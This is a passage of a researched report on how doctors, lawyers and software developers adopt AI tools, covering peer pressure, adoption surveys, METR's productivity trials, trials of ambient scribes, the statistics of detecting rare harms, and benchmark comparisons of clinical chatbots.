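Doctors are subject to a second rule, the Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which led to the creation of the Open Payments database in 2013 (Sayed, Ross and colleagues, *Industry Payments to US Physicians by Specialty and Product Type*, 2024). There is little evidence that patients use the database to choose a doctor, according to Public Citizen's *The Continuing Influence of Industry Payments to U.S. Physicians* (2024), but Persaud and colleagues used it to find payments that endorsers hadn't disclosed. The act covers makers of drugs, devices and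 medical supplies that federal health programmes pay for. A company that offers only a chatbot generally falls outside it, and payments to residents are exempt in any case. Researchers therefore have no public record they could use to repeat the study for AI tools or to find payments that ambassadors hide.

### Advocates who teach safe use

Advocates can also make a tool safer. People will use a free chatbot whether or not anyone promotes it, and someone who knows it well can show them how to check its citations and what information to keep out of it. DataDrivenMed's *OpenEvidence Assessment*, an educator's guide from April 2026, for example, warns trainees that free access can lead them to overlook privacy rules, and advises them to judge each function separately because some are more reliable than others. Frequent users are also likely to find faults that a short test would miss, and Elsevier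 asks its ambassadors for regular feedback on the product.

An ambassador gives her feedback to the company and tells her colleagues about the benefits. Companies and hospitals could change that fairly cheaply. Doximity could pay $10 for each confirmed wrong answer, as well as for each new clinician, and publish a list of the errors. A hospital could ask its champion to send all staff a monthly report of the errors she finds, and judge her on those reports instead of on the number of users.

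## Pressure from rivals, clients and managers: the case of law firms

Large law firms usually buy their AI tools and decide which lawyers may use them. Harvey and Legora, two of the best-known, help lawyers research the law, review documents and draft contracts. Lawyers seem keen to have such tools. Bloomberg Law's *Law Firms Adopt AI Tools at Unheard-Of Pace as Enthusiasm Grows* (2026) quotes Katrina Dittmer, who directs legal innovation in the US offices of Eversheds Sutherland, a large international firm, as saying that lawyers there ask to join trials because they "don't want to fall behind". A lawyer with this fear may have looked only at what other lawyers are doing and not at the tool's drafts, but a survey would count that lawyer as a user, just like one who wants the tool because it drafts well.

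### Why organisations copy each other

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell tried to explain why organisations in the same field become so alike. They thought some of the pressure to conform comes from those an organisation depends on, such as its customers and the government, and some from the training and professional networks its staff share with people at other organisations. The rest comes from uncertainty, because managers who can't tell which methods work copy organisations that seem successful. DiMaggio and Powell argued that these pressures can make organisations more similar without making them more efficient.

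Partners at a law firm choosing an AI tool can't easily measure whether the tool makes their contracts better, but they can read that a leading rival has bought it.

Unlike people in an information cascade, a firm may copy other firms just to look competent to its clients, even if its partners privately doubt that the tool is any good. An unfavourable study may not deter a firm that mainly worries about looking out of date.

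In *Management Fashion*, the management scholar Eric Abrahamson (1996) defined a management fashion as a fairly short-lived shared belief that a technique is at the forefront of management progress. People expect managers to use efficient methods and to keep improving them. Since it is often unclear which methods are efficient, managers adopt the ones that others believe to be both rational and new. Consulting firms, management gurus, business schools and the business press compete to supply these methods, and so decide what looks up to date.

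His main example is the quality circle, a regular meeting at which workers discuss how to improve their product. By one estimate, 90 percent of the 500 largest US companies adopted quality circles in the early 1980s. A later survey found that more than 80 percent of the adopters had dropped them by 1987. Abrahamson and Fairchild's *Management Fashion* found that people wrote about such a fashion in emotional, unreasoned terms while it was rising and more carefully once it was in decline, after most companies had already made their choice.

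Legal AI has some of the marks of a fashion. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) describes celebrity ambassadors and combined valuations of $20 billion. But Abrahamson thought managers also adopt fashions to deal with real problems, and a fashionable tool can be a good one. If firms are still paying for Harvey in five years, the comparison to quality circles will be weaker, though that won't show that the firms' clients are better off.

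### How a large firm takes up a tool

A law firm's adoption of AI often begins with a client. Jeff Cody, the managing partner of Norton Rose Fulbright, told Bloomberg Law that most of the firm's clients expect lawyers to use AI, while some in highly regulated sectors are less tolerant of it. So the firm has to find out what each client will accept.

The firm then reviews the tool's security. Because lawyers must keep clients' documents confidential, the firm needs to know where an uploaded document goes and who else could see it. Bhavisa Patel of Eversheds Sutherland says in LexisNexis' *Scaling up* that a buyer should also understand how the tool produces its answers and how people are likely to use them. The chief information officer at Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner told Bloomberg Law that vetting, training and governance were slowing adoption, but that the lawyers were eager.

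The firm then runs a pilot with a small group. In *Law Firm AI Rollouts Depend On Buy-In, Not Bigger Budgets*, Evans, Mohan and Williams-Range (2026) recommend training associates, the lawyers below partner level, on case files about fictional companies. Some firms could also use such files in the pilot, without risk to clients. A firm that wrote the files itself would know the right answers and could count the tool's mistakes.

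Licences are expensive, so a firm may buy only a few at first. Lawyers without one can see that their colleagues have one, and some ask for their own. The innovation team can then truthfully tell the partners that demand is strong, and the firm buys more. Addleshaw Goddard, a London firm, is giving Harvey to a workforce of more than 3,400, according to Law360's *Addleshaw Goddard, Harvey Partner On Firmwide AI Adoption*.

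Bloomberg Law reports that many firms sign contracts for only one year because new products appear so quickly. This makes it easier to drop a bad tool, but it also leaves firms little time to study a tool before they have to decide whether to renew.

### How many lawyers use AI

LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed 543 British legal professionals in mid-2026 and found that 94 percent used AI. *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reports that the figure was 11 percent in 2023, 41 percent in 2024 and 61 percent in 2025. 8am (2026), which sells software to law firms, ran the main American survey in September and October 2025. In that survey, 69 percent of legal professionals said they used generative AI for work, up from 31 percent a year earlier.

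| Survey | Who answered | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis, mid-2026 | 543 UK legal professionals | 94% use AI |
| 8am, autumn 2025 | About 1,400 legal professionals, mostly in small North American firms | 69% use generative AI; 34% say their firm has adopted AI made for lawyers |
| Bloomberg Law, on 2025 | 40 firms with at least 500 lawyers | All 40 use AI made for lawyers |
| Chambers, reported by Evans and colleagues in 2026 | 4,853 associates at 64 large US firms | 33% find Harvey the most valuable AI tool in their daily work |

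People who use AI are probably more likely to answer a survey about it, especially one from a company that sells it, so 94 percent may be too high. That figure also includes occasional users. Three-quarters of the British respondents used AI at least once a week, and 34 percent used it daily. The 8am sample includes many people who aren't lawyers, such as paralegals and office staff.

The share of lawyers worried about inaccurate or invented output rose from 57 to 83 percent over roughly the period in which British use rose from 11 to 94 percent. At least 77 percent of respondents must therefore both use AI and worry about its errors. If lawyers were adopting AI because they had become convinced it was accurate, one would expect the worry to fall. Pressure to adopt would explain the pattern, but there are other possible explanations. AI can save time even if lawyers have to check everything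 it writes, and they may have learned about its errors by using it or by reading about colleagues who got into trouble.

### What comes from rivals

LawNext's *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that 39 percent of respondents to the 8am survey felt no pressure to keep up with competitors' use of AI, and another 29 percent felt minimal pressure. At most a third felt more than that. In firms with 21 or more lawyers, only 17 percent felt no pressure. Secondary reports often misstate these figures.

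Only about 5 percent of the respondents, or roughly 70 people, were in that last group, so the 17 percent represents about 12 people. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 27 percent. But even 27 percent is well below 39, so the difference between large and small firms is probably real.

One explanation, which Sherman reports in *Small to Midsize Law Firms Not Feeling the AI Adoption Squeeze*, is that midsize firms feel less pressure because similar firms aren't using AI either. DiMaggio and Powell would have expected this, since firms compare themselves with their peers. The pressure could therefore rise quickly once a few midsize firms start using AI.

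Bloomberg Law asks large firms what share of their lawyers use various tools, and the firms can use the survey to see how they rank on technology. A firm that wants to look advanced therefore has a reason to get more of its lawyers using a tool, whatever they do with it.

The way law firms charge also suggests that rivalry matters. US firms' technology spending rose 9.7 percent, according to LawNext's *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% As Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026), though clients still pay 90 percent of legal fees through standard hourly rates. Harvey's law-firm customers estimated that an ordinary user saves 15.7 hours a month. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour, her firm would lose $7,850 a month in fees unless she filled that time with other paid work or the firm raised her rate. Some firms surely have enough work to fill the time. Others may be buying the tool because they expect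 to lose clients altogether if rivals work faster.

### What comes from clients

Surveys differ on how much pressure clients are putting on firms. In the 8am survey, only 6 percent of respondents said clients were asking for lower prices because of AI, and the company called client pressure "minimal". But in a spring 2026 survey by Litera, another software supplier, 85 percent of firms reported client pressure on their AI investment decisions, according to BriefGlance's *Client Pressure Accelerates AI Adoption in Legal Sector*. Just over half said clients had directly influenced those decisions.

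The Litera and 8am findings could both be right. A client can press a firm to invest in AI without asking for a discount. Litera may also have reached larger firms than 8am, where 83 percent of respondents worked alone or in firms of up to five lawyers. A bank's legal department might ask every firm it hires what software it uses, which a family lawyer's clients may never do. Litera's figure deserves some caution, though, because the company gains if firms believe that their clients want them to spend more.

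Clients can also put pressure on a firm without asking it for anything. *Law firms' billing model faces disruption as clients turn to AI* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports that companies increasingly do legal work in-house with AI tools. In the British survey, 89 percent of in-house lawyers used AI at least weekly, compared with 68 percent of lawyers in small firms and just over half of barristers. A firm whose client has Harvey may find it awkward to explain why its own lawyers take longer to do the same work.

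### What comes from colleagues and managers

Alma Asay, the chief innovation officer at Crowell & Moring, told Bloomberg Law that lawyers ask her whether the firm is "doing anything with agents", meaning AI that carries out tasks with little supervision. She first asks them what problem they are trying to solve. Fashion seems to prompt their question more than need does, though some of them presumably have a good answer to hers.

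Technology managers mostly hear from lawyers who want a tool. The Chambers survey also reached lawyers who don't, and it found broad scepticism about AI among associates, many of whom did not feel confident using it. Evans and colleagues note that confidence was not strongly related to how much a firm spent, and was highest where training was good and senior lawyers used AI themselves. They conclude that the "AI mandate needs to come from the top", with no exceptions. Such a mandate may well raise confidence and use, but an associate who is wary of a tool because it invents cases also needs evidence about its errors.

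The best data on what employers' encouragement does come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2024 in 11 occupations, including legal professionals and software developers. About 43 percent said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, and 6 percent said their employer banned it. The researchers compared workers of similar age, sex and experience in the same occupation:

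| What the employer did | Had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Provided a company chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7 percent with no employer initiative and 28 percent with all three. Encouragement, which costs almost nothing, was associated with more use than a paid chatbot was. Some employers go further. Humlum and Vestergaard mention that the online-shopping company Shopify has made AI use a baseline expectation for its staff.

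Employers may encourage chatbots where staff already like them, so the figures don't prove that encouragement causes use. Humlum and Vestergaard treat the comparison as descriptive. But they found that firms' age, size and similar traits explained very little about which employers encouraged use, and the pattern held when they relied on co-workers' accounts of the employer's policy. Encouragement therefore probably causes at least some of the extra use.

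Workers whose employers encouraged them to use chatbots also reported saving more time and doing better work than other users. They may have been right, or they may have been inclined to see the benefits their employers expected. The researchers used official records to check earnings and hours, and found no average effect larger than 2 percent on either. Workers could still have saved time, since most of them spent it on other tasks, but neither measure would show whether the quality of their work had changed.

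Pressure from employers can't be the whole explanation, since 41 percent of the Danish workers had used a chatbot without any initiative from their employer. In *From Exposure to Adoption*, Henseke (2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries and found that, in jobs suited to AI, workers with degrees and those with a say in workplace decisions were more likely to use it. American lawyers in small firms fit this pattern. Most feel little or no pressure from rivals or clients, but they have taken up AI anyway, presumably because it is cheap and saves them time. The evidence that pressure drives adoption is much stronger for large firms.

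### Whether the firm's review works as a filter

Large law firms, like hospitals that buy an ambient scribe, have checks on the tools they adopt, so rivalry between firms doesn't necessarily bring in untested ones. Lawyers who use a free chatbot on their own bypass those checks. A tool that lawyers get through their firm should therefore be safer than one they find themselves.

This argument has some merit. Bloomberg Law found that large firms trained an average of 78 percent of their lawyers in AI and that most had a policy on its use. In the 8am sample, 54 percent of respondents said their firm had no AI training and no plans for any, and only 9 percent said it had a written policy that it actively enforced. Encouragement can also help if it moves lawyers from a personal chatbot account to a tool whose supplier has promised to keep documents confidential.

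But the review, like a hospital's, mostly checks for privacy and security. When LexisNexis asked British lawyers what mattered when choosing a technology provider, 59 percent named data privacy and security, 40 percent transparency about how the provider uses AI, and 39 percent human oversight. Training and policies don't prevent every mistake either. Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious American firms, had to apologise to a judge for a filing full of errors.

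Lawyers can also use AI without waiting for their firm's review. Legal Futures' *The AI question law firms should answer before a client asks it* (2026) says that lawyers at most firms are already using AI, whether or not the firm has approved it. A slow review may encourage this if lawyers who feel they are falling behind won't wait.

Clients could do more to check how law firms use AI if they knew more about it. In Bloomberg Law's *2026 State of Practice* (2026), a survey of more than 750 legal professionals, four in ten of those at law firms said their firm did not disclose lawyers' AI use on bills at all. A client can't compare the contracts a lawyer drafted with AI to the rest if it doesn't know which ones they are.

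Tony Randle of the British firm Shoosmiths told LexisNexis that buyers need "evidence that goes beyond mere vendor assertions". So far they have little of it. *The Impact of Legal AI* describes a study of 40 organisations that use Harvey, published by the research company RSGI in November 2025. Harvey commissioned the study on the understanding that RSGI's findings would be independent. Two-thirds of the participants had used the product for more than a year, so the study would have missed most firms that tried it and gave up. All the law firms said their lawyers would be upset or disappointed to lose Harvey, and 85 percent of participants agreed that it made legal work faster, though the time savings were mostly estimates. Buyers can't learn from the study how often Harvey gets the law wrong.

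## Why satisfied users can misjudge a tool

The law firms that said their lawyers would be upset to lose Harvey probably meant it. But people can like a tool and still be wrong about how much time it saves or how often it causes harm, so their honest answers can mislead colleagues who ask about it. They may also keep quiet about its failures.

### Developers who thought they were faster

In early 2025 METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do, tested whether AI made experienced programmers faster. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the randomised trial, which involved 16 developers of large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined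 whether they could use AI on that task. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's models of the time.

Before the trial, the developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 percent. In fact, tasks took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI. The developers had recorded the working times themselves, yet they still believed AI had made them faster.

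They were reasonably good at judging time in general, and their forecasts for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). But they did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way.

Screen recordings suggest what misled them. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then undid all the changes and wrote the code himself. Another said working with AI "felt like less effort", which is easy to mistake for taking less time.

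The result applies to developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and those projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warn against assuming that AI slowed down other programmers too. With only 16 developers in the study, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent.

Users can also underestimate a tool. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which programmers who used GitHub Copilot to build a simple web server finished 56 percent faster but estimated their gain at about 35 percent. Across the research on coding assistants, though, people's impressions are more favourable than the measurements. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed studies that used 187 different measures of productivity and related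 outcomes. Results based on opinion were largely positive, while objective and statistically tested results included many more neutral and negative ones.

### Why METR struggled to repeat the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report the results, which look quite different from the first trial's:

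| Trial | Developers | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025 | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025 | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new data unreliable, mainly because developers had become so attached to AI. More of them refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without it. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks on which he couldn't use AI. The trial left out many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, so it probably understates the gain.

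METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. And developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken if they worked on something else while an AI agent did it.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* tries to estimate how much the missing developers and tasks matter. The overall speedup in the data is about 6 percent, rising to about 20 percent under assumptions that deliberately favour AI.

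More recent evidence points to larger gains. METR spent 11 weeks in late 2026 studying AI's effect on research at Anthropic, and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times that pace, depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

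The developers in the first trial were wrong to say that AI made them faster, but many developers who say so today are probably right. A colleague who heard both groups would have had no way to tell which to believe.

Users find it even harder to say how much faster AI makes them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked about the value of their work, the median gain was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be correct, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but her project may not have needed one.

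METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. The researchers also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. They could see public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

Users' estimates can also change a great deal in a year. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports that in a survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68 to 26 percent. Coding tools improved over that year, so they probably weren't saving less time. Perhaps the earlier answers were too high, or developers had begun to take some of the savings for granted.

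### Doctors who felt better but saved little time

Companies sell ambient scribes as a way to save doctors time. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), by Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, reports a two-month randomised trial with 238 physicians. One group could use a scribe called Nabla, another could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, and the rest wrote their notes as usual.

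The time Nabla users spent on each note fell by 41 seconds, compared with 18 seconds in the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. That 23-second difference would add up to about eight minutes over a day with 20 patients. DAX users saved no detectable time. But burnout scores improved by about 7 percent relative to the controls among users of both tools, so the scribes seem to have helped doctors in some way other than saving time.

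The doctors may have found editing a draft less tiring than writing a note from memory. Their reported task load also fell, though for Nabla chance could not quite be ruled out. But every doctor knew whether she had a scribe, and hope or novelty can also improve survey answers. Lukac and colleagues want larger trials to confirm the effect on burnout.

A second randomised trial, in Wisconsin, had a similar result. Consultant360 reports that practitioners with a scribe became less exhausted and disengaged, but their professional fulfilment did not rise significantly.

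Harvey, the lead author of a study in Hawaii, has no connection with the legal tool. Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, compared what 79 clinicians said about a scribe with what the records system had logged:

| | Before the scribe | With the scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians who said they spent 8 or more hours a week on records outside clinic hours | 25 of 79 | 6 of 79 |
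| Logged after-hours time, frequent users | 27.5 minutes a day | 23.9 minutes a day |
| Logged time on notes, frequent users | 66.2 minutes a day | 52.6 minutes a day |
| Clinicians' rating of their ability to give patients undivided attention, out of 5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Patients who said the clinician definitely listened carefully, frequent users | 92.6% | 93.2% |

The logs show a real saving of almost 14 minutes a day on notes. But most clinicians reported saving hours a week outside the clinic, where the logged saving was under four minutes a day and could have been chance. Part of the gap may arise because the system counts weekday work as after-hours only before 7 am or after 5:30 pm. The logs in the table also cover only frequent users, while everyone answered the survey. But frequent users averaged little more than two hours of logged after-hours work over a five-day week before the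 pilot, so it is hard to see how so many clinicians could have saved several hours.

The clinicians also felt they were paying patients more attention, but the patients' ratings barely changed. Those ratings were already so high that they had little room to rise.

A much larger study of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions also found modest time savings. HealthDay (2026) reports that clinicians who adopted a scribe spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation. ReachMD's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (2026) gives this figure per eight-hour session and reports no significant change in after-hours work. Study co-author Rebecca Mishuris told Mass General Brigham that savings of this size were "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

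Studies without a control group can make a tool's benefits look larger than they are. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days with a scribe, but some of them might have felt better without it. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a recent review, included 13 studies of scribes, only two of which were randomised.

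A doctor who feels less tired can also overlook what the scribe gets wrong. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported that clinically significant errors occurred "occasionally". The most common errors were missing information and wrong pronouns. A wrong pronoun is easy to spot, but the doctor has to remember what the patient said to notice that something is missing, and the scribe is supposed to spare her that effort. People still write better clinical notes than AI does, according to a study described in MDLinx's *AI scribes hit the ‘modest savings’ chapter*.

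### Harms too rare for one user to see

Suppose that a chatbot causes serious harm in one consultation in 10,000. (The figure is invented, because nobody knows the real one.) A doctor who uses the chatbot 1,000 times a year will get through the year without causing such a harm with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 = 0.905

So about nine doctors in ten could honestly tell their colleagues that they'd had no trouble with it. In April 2026, OpenEvidence said its chatbot was used in 27 million consultations a month. If it caused serious harm at the hypothetical rate of one in 10,000 consultations, it would harm 2,700 patients a month.

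Asking several colleagues doesn't help much. Among ten such doctors, there is a 37 percent chance that none has caused a serious harm in the past year. If doctors recognise only one in ten of these harms as caused by the chatbot, there is the same chance that a hundred doctors have none to report.

Statisticians use the *rule of three* to work out how much a clean record proves. If something has not happened in n independent tries, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate is below about 3/n. To see why, let p be the rate at which a clean record would be only 5 percent likely:

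(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so np is about 3.

After 1,000 uses without a serious harm, a doctor can therefore conclude only that the rate of serious harm is probably below 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times the rate in the example. To be confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, she would need 30,000 uses without a serious harm, which would take her 30 years. These figures assume that she would notice every harm. If she would notice only one in ten, 1,000 uses with no harm noticed would rule out only rates above about 3 in 100.

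Trials can have the same limit. In the UCLA trial, doctors used an AI scribe in roughly 15,000 visits and reported one mild safety event and no serious ones. By the rule of three, the absence of serious events in that many visits rules out a rate of serious harm above about 1 in 5,000, provided that the doctors noticed and reported everything.

A tool that causes some harm can still be an improvement, because doctors also make mistakes without it. If they would otherwise seriously harm 2 patients in 10,000, a chatbot that reduced this to 1 would be worth using. But a doctor who saw one of its failures might well warn her colleagues against it, because she couldn't see the harms it had prevented. To detect this difference reliably, a trial would need about 235,000 consultations with the chatbot and as many without it.

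### Costs that fall on other people

Users never learn about some of the harms a tool causes. If an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of a note, the mistake may not matter until another doctor reads the note a year later, and the first doctor will go on recommending the tool in good faith.

There is good evidence that AI tools can create extra work for their users' colleagues. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that started using AI coding tools at different times. The tools made engineers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output rose by less. When firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code, wrote more comments on it and sent back a larger share of the changes for revision.

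An engineer with an AI agent could therefore time her own work perfectly and still overstate how much the tool helps her team. The Atlassian survey is consistent with this, since engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did, according to InfoQ. A firm that asks only the people who write code with AI will hear too little about the extra work for the people who check that code.

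### What colleagues don't tell each other

Even when users notice a failure, they may not mention it. Suppose 100 lawyers try a drafting tool and 20 of them have a bad experience. If 60 percent of the satisfied lawyers talk about the tool but only 10 percent of the dissatisfied ones do, their colleagues will hear 48 good reports and 2 bad ones. The failure rate will seem to be 4 percent instead of 20 percent.

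One reason to keep quiet is that AI use can damage a professional's reputation. Yang, Dai and colleagues, in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, tested this in August and September 2024 with 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals. Each clinician read one of three versions of a story in which a physician prescribes a new drug for a patient with diabetes. The prescription was always the same, but the physician's use of AI differed. The clinicians then rated the physician on scales from 1 to 7:

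| Physician in the story | Clinical skill | Overall competence |
|---|---|---|
| Did not use AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| Used AI to check a decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| Used AI as the main basis for a decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

The same clinicians rated generative AI as slightly useful for making accurate assessments (4.30), and more useful if their institution had customised it (4.96). Yet they thought less of a physician who used it. They may have been right to worry about a doctor who lets a chatbot decide, but they also gave a rating about a point lower to a doctor who used it only to check her own decision.

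The survey measured reactions to one written story at one health system, and only a small minority of the invited clinicians finished it. The stigma has probably weakened since 2024, as Yang and colleagues expected, and doctors now openly recommend OpenEvidence to each other. But the clinicians were more forgiving of a doctor who used AI only as a check, so doctors have a reason to describe their use that way even when they relied on the answer.

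Fear of looking bad also changes how people use AI when money is at stake. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations and promised the best of them another job at double the pay. Workers whose reliance on the AI stayed private switched to its answer 30.5 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for those who knew that an evaluator could see how often they followed it. The observed workers were also less accurate, at 76.4 percent compared with 79.1 percent, although Almog had told them that the evaluator would judge them on expected accuracy.

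Their fears were justified, because when returning workers rated each other, they penalised a person slightly more for following three extra AI recommendations than for getting one answer wrong.

Some people hide their AI use. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 workers in law, computing, research and other fields. Some saw removing the telltale signs of AI from their work as proof of expertise. The researchers found that this made it harder for coworkers to learn from each other. They also cite a survey in which 53 percent of employees did not tell their employer they used AI.

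Stigma around using AI slows adoption, because people can't copy a colleague who hides her use, and this leaves more time for safety testing. But it also hides failures. To warn her firm that a chatbot invented a case, a lawyer has to admit that she used it and nearly trusted it. If she quietly fixes the brief instead, nobody else learns to look out for the same mistake.

Open encouragement removes part of this problem, because nobody needs to hide a tool that the managing partner wants everyone to use. But staff may then have a reason to play down the tool's faults, just as in-house champions may.

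### What users get right

Professionals' opinions of their tools are still useful. They notice slow tools and obvious errors, and a doctor is the best judge of whether she feels less tired. If an AI scribe relieves her exhaustion, that is a real benefit, even if it saves her only a few minutes.

Users can also be good at telling where a tool helps. The developers in METR's first trial said that AI was most useful on unfamiliar work and least useful where they were experts. The measurements tended to support this, because AI slowed the developers down more on tasks they knew well. They overestimated how much AI helped overall, but they could have given a colleague good advice about which tasks to use it for.

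Whether users keep a tool is informative too. After that trial ended, 69 percent of the developers kept using Cursor. Becker and colleagues think it unlikely that the developers did so only because they misjudged their speed. They may have valued the lower effort or expected to get faster with practice. Developers later turned down paid work because they would have had to do without AI, and their willingness to give up money is stronger evidence than a favourable survey answer.

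People who keep using a tool, as OpenEvidence's returning users do, are judging it only by what they notice. An engineer's colleagues can therefore tell her much more about the mistakes they have caught, and how they caught them, than about how safe the tool is.

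## What tests had shown once the tools were in common use

In January 2026 OpenEvidence reported that about 400,000 American physicians consulted it every day. Researchers looking for peer-reviewed studies of the chatbot up to that month found eleven. Lawyers had also used AI for some time before anyone carefully tested their research tools. Engineers had a warning about the security of AI-written code before the best-known coding assistant went on sale, but they adopted such tools anyway.

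### Small studies of a widely used chatbot

The review of those eleven studies, *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, reports that the chatbot did best on questions that a clinical guideline answers directly, and that its accuracy varied on complicated cases. It did not invent references but sometimes misinterpreted real ones. A busy doctor could easily miss these errors because the cited paper exists and looks relevant. Three of the eleven studies used OpenEvidence only as a comparison for another tool.

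Some of the studies were very small. The New York Times report in the Miami Herald lists Mayo Clinic work among the studies that found answers from the chatbot OpenEvidence generally accurate. A Mayo Clinic study of the chatbot covered five cases, according to *Utility of the Medical Knowledge AI Copilot, OpenEvidence*. Even if all five answers had been perfect, the true error rate could have been as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

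Pharmacists have since found mistakes in OpenEvidence's answers. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues in Wisconsin, in which the tool recommended a dangerously high dose of a heart drug. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply to the question. These few examples don't show how often it makes mistakes. But doctors ask OpenEvidence about treatment more than twice as often as about diagnosis, so mistakes about drugs matter more than a low error rate on diagnostic puzzles would suggest.

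### Two comparisons with opposite winners

On June 12, 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a comparison of two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose models. Eric Oermann of NYU Langone Health and his colleagues gave all five 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 items from HealthBench, a set of health questions that OpenAI developed. The general models came out ahead on both, as TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* reports:

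| Model | MedQA, correct | HealthBench, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 |

On MedQA, Claude and OpenEvidence differed by three questions out of 500. The gap on HealthBench was much larger, but a panel of AI models did the grading. According to Spichak, the paper's peer reviewers also pointed out that the general models' training data may have included the benchmark answers.

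The researchers responded by adding 100 questions that physicians had asked a chatbot. Twelve physicians rated the answers for correctness, clarity, completeness and safety without knowing which tool had written them. Three physicians rated each answer. The general models again scored highest, and the two clinical tools did about as well as the AI summary at the top of a Google search.

Both companies objected. UpToDate complained that the sample was small, that nobody could reproduce it, and that the study had no rigorous standard for a correct answer. OpenEvidence called for a retraction. It accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest, because they had asked to use its system to power their own medical AI and it had refused. Oermann replied that he and his colleagues stood by the results and had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

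Daniel Nadler of OpenEvidence also criticized the use of MedQA, citing "the obvious data contamination issue". The criticism was fair, but contamination could also have inflated the perfect MedQA score that OpenEvidence's own model got three months later.

The 100 real questions are better evidence, and two outside experts told Spichak they found this part of the study the most compelling. One of them, the MIT researcher Marzyeh Ghassemi, also thought the physicians' ratings would favour general models because those models write more fluently, though a fluent answer can still contain bad advice.

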